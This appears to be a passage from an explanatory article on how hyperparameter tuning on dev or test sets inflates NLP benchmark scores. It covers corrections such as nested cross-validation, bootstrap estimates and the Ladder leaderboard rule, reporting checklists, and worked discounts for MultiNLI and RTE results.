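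Expected validation performance is computed from dev scores, so it includes selection optimism and rises with it as the number of trials grows. The calculation also assumes random search, whereas someone tuning by hand bases each trial on the last.

The same curve can give readers a rough idea of how large an unreported search was. Dodge and colleagues needed about 55 random trials, or 18 days on one GPU, before the expected score of BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model, matched its published SQuAD dev score. On SciTail, an entailment dataset built from science questions, matching the published scores took from 2 trials for a word-overlap baseline to 20 for the SciTail paper's new model.

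### Corrections for small datasets

Nested cross-validation removed nearly all of the bias in Varma and Simon's simulations. It suits a task like RTE because every example is used for both choosing and testing, but never for both in the same round. With five folds, researchers hold out each fifth of the data in turn for testing and repeat the whole search on the other four fifths, choosing a configuration by an inner cross-validation. To get a final system, they run the search once more on all the data.

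Each held-out fifth may lead to a different configuration, so the average score on the fifths estimates how well the search procedure works. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, calculate that K folds and C configurations require training K²C + K + 1 models, including the final one. With five folds and thirty configurations, that is 756 models, against 151 for ordinary cross-validation. Fregonara and colleagues used about 8,000 GPU-hours for their 36,000 models, and at that average rate 756 models would take about 170 hours. That is practical for RTE, but hardly for MultiNLI, where a single held-out set works well anyway.

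Cory-Wright and Gómez measured the effect on 13 real regression datasets. Ordinary cross-validation underestimated the chosen model's test error by 10 to 12 per cent. With an outer loop, the estimate was too high by 0.2 per cent for decision trees and 5.8 per cent for the other type of model. Their method also changes how the model is chosen, so the outer loop may not account for the whole difference.

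*The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies signals of correct answers inside language models, found similar scores with nested and ordinary cross-validation for two models. The differences were +0.005 and −0.026 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is weak evidence that tuning is harmless, because ordinary cross-validation used a fixed setting instead of the best of the ten candidates.

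Nested cross-validation corrects only for selection. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns that it can't correct for wrong labels, an unrepresentative sample, or related examples on both sides of the outer split.

Tsamardinos and colleagues offer a much cheaper correction, which needs only the saved predictions of every configuration. For thirty configurations on RTE's 277 dev examples, it works like this:

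1. Draw 277 examples at random with replacement. About 175 different examples will be in the draw and about 102 will be left out.
2. Find the configuration with the best score on the drawn examples.
3. Score that configuration on the examples left out.
4. Repeat a few hundred times and average the scores from step 3.

The average estimates the chosen configuration's accuracy on new data, and the spread of the scores gives a confidence interval. The method trains no new models, and its bias in their experiments was similar to that of nested cross-validation. They developed it for cross-validation but note that it also works with a single held-out set, so a team could use it on any GLUE dev set.

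The method corrects only for choices among the saved predictions. If each run kept its best checkpoint by dev score, the team must save the predictions of every checkpoint and count each one as a candidate. It also can't account for design changes the team made after looking at earlier dev scores.

### Leaderboards that show only real improvements

Organisers can limit how much leaderboard scores reveal about the test labels. Under the Ladder, a rule proposed by Blum and Hardt, a team sees a new score only if it beats the team's best score so far by more than a set margin. The new score is rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise, the team sees its old best score again. This prevents a team from collecting many tiny gains and combining them, as in the majority-vote attack.

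With the Ladder, the error in the best score shown grows at worst roughly like the cube root of (ln k)/n for k submissions and n test examples. Leaving out constant factors, the limit for 1,000 submissions on 10,000 examples is 8.8 points, compared with 31.6 if every score is public. For ten submissions, the limit is 6.1 points with the Ladder and 3.2 if every score is public, so the Ladder's guarantee is useful only when there are many submissions.

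Blum and Hardt also designed a version that needs no preset margin and shows a new score only when the improvement is statistically significant. It had only a small bias under their attack. On the real submissions to the Kaggle photo contest, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard.

The Ladder gives weaker protection if a participant has several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also hides small but real improvements. If two MultiNLI systems' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference between them is about 0.23 points, so a margin of two standard errors would hide any improvement below 0.46 points. The Ladder can't protect a public dev set, because researchers compute those scores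 on their own computers.

### What checklists require

Dodge and colleagues drew up a reporting checklist that includes the data splits, the dev score for each test score, the search ranges, the number of trials and the method of choosing settings. They checked 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading NLP conference. They found that 92 per cent described their splits and 74 per cent gave at least some of their best settings, but only 24 per cent gave dev accuracy and 10 per cent gave the number of trials. No paper reported everything on the list.

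Conferences have since adopted some of these items. In its 2020 call for papers, EMNLP asked authors for the dev score behind every test score, as van der Goot notes. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, asked authors in its 2024 checklist whether they had specified their data splits and hyperparameters and how they chose them.

Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025), in *In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?*, propose a newer checklist for evaluating systems on benchmarks. They want authors to report whether they used the benchmark during development, whether they trained on it, which version of the model they ran, and at least one significance test, and to provide the evaluation code and the model's raw output. The list leaves out the number of configurations tried, which readers need to estimate the inflation. The bootstrap correction needs predictions from every candidate, so raw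 output from the final system alone isn't enough.

### Discounting a suspect score

Readers who suspect that a score comes from the data used to choose the system can estimate the inflation from the size of that dataset and the number of configurations tried. The calculation combines the standard error of a single score with the expected maximum over that many tries. It assumes that the configurations are equally good and that their scores have a correlation of 0.8.

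| Configurations tried | Discount, in standard errors of one score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 1.1 |

For 30 trials, this discount is near the top of the range of half to one standard error that Fregonara and colleagues measured on real models, so it is fairly cautious. If a paper doesn't give the number of trials, a rough guess is enough, because going from 10 to 100 trials adds only 0.4 standard errors to the discount. The discount is too small for a long search in which each trial builds on earlier scores.

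Readers can then check how the authors tuned the baseline. If they tuned it on the same set with the same number of trials, its score is inflated by about as much, and most of the inflation cancels out in the comparison. If they copied its score from an earlier paper's test results or trained it once with default settings, the full discount applies to the reported improvement.

Suppose one paper reports an improvement of 0.4 points on the matched MultiNLI dev set and another reports 2 points on the RTE dev set. Both chose the best of 30 configurations on the dev set and compared it with an untuned baseline.

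| | MultiNLI matched dev | RTE dev |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 9,815 | 277 |
| Assumed accuracy, per cent | 85 | 75 |
| Standard error of one score, points | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Reported improvement, points | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Discount for 30 trials, points | 0.33 | 2.4 |
| Improvement left, points | 0.07 | −0.4 |
| Standard error of the difference, points | 0.23 | 1.6 |

The MultiNLI improvement shrinks to about seven sentence pairs, far less than its standard error. The RTE improvement, which looked five times as large, amounts to five or six examples, slightly fewer than tuning alone would be expected to produce. These results provide almost no evidence that the new system is better than the baseline, though they don't show that it is worse.

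To stay two standard errors above zero after the discount, an improvement would have to be about 0.8 points on MultiNLI (nearly 80 pairs) and 5.7 points on RTE (16 examples). If both papers had tuned their baselines as much as their new models, the discount would mostly disappear. The MultiNLI improvement would then be about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive, and the RTE improvement would be only 1.2 standard errors.

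### Is disclosure enough?

Many researchers hold that nobody should ever tune on test data. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022), a study of errors in data scientists' code, says test data should be used "just once", to evaluate the final model. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) also calls for separate samples for choosing and evaluating, and it kept them separate through nested cross-validation with five outer and five inner folds.

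Fregonara and colleagues think a complete ban on test-tuning leaves some researchers with no good option. If the published results on a benchmark come from test-tuning, a new team that tunes on a separate set will have a system that looks worse than it is, and may struggle to publish. They therefore accept openly disclosed test-tuning when a team compares its system only with others tuned in the same way.

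The argument holds only if the models were tuned equally, which readers can rarely check. Fregonara and colleagues themselves cite a study in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test set, reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body. Gevers and colleagues mention that the developers of Llama 4, Meta's language model, submitted 27 private variants to Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and readers can't allow for such attempts unless they know about them.

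Authors who disclose test-tuning also have to report the number of trials, and even then a test-tuned score is too high as an estimate of accuracy on new data. New work on MultiNLI has little reason to accept this, since authors can avoid the problem by choosing configurations on a held-out 5 per cent of the training data. The case for test-tuning is stronger when a team must compare its system with old results that nobody can rerun. The team can then report two scores from the same set of trained models. The score for the configuration chosen on separate data is the one to quote as the system's accuracy, and the score for the configuration chosen on the test set is for comparison with the old results.
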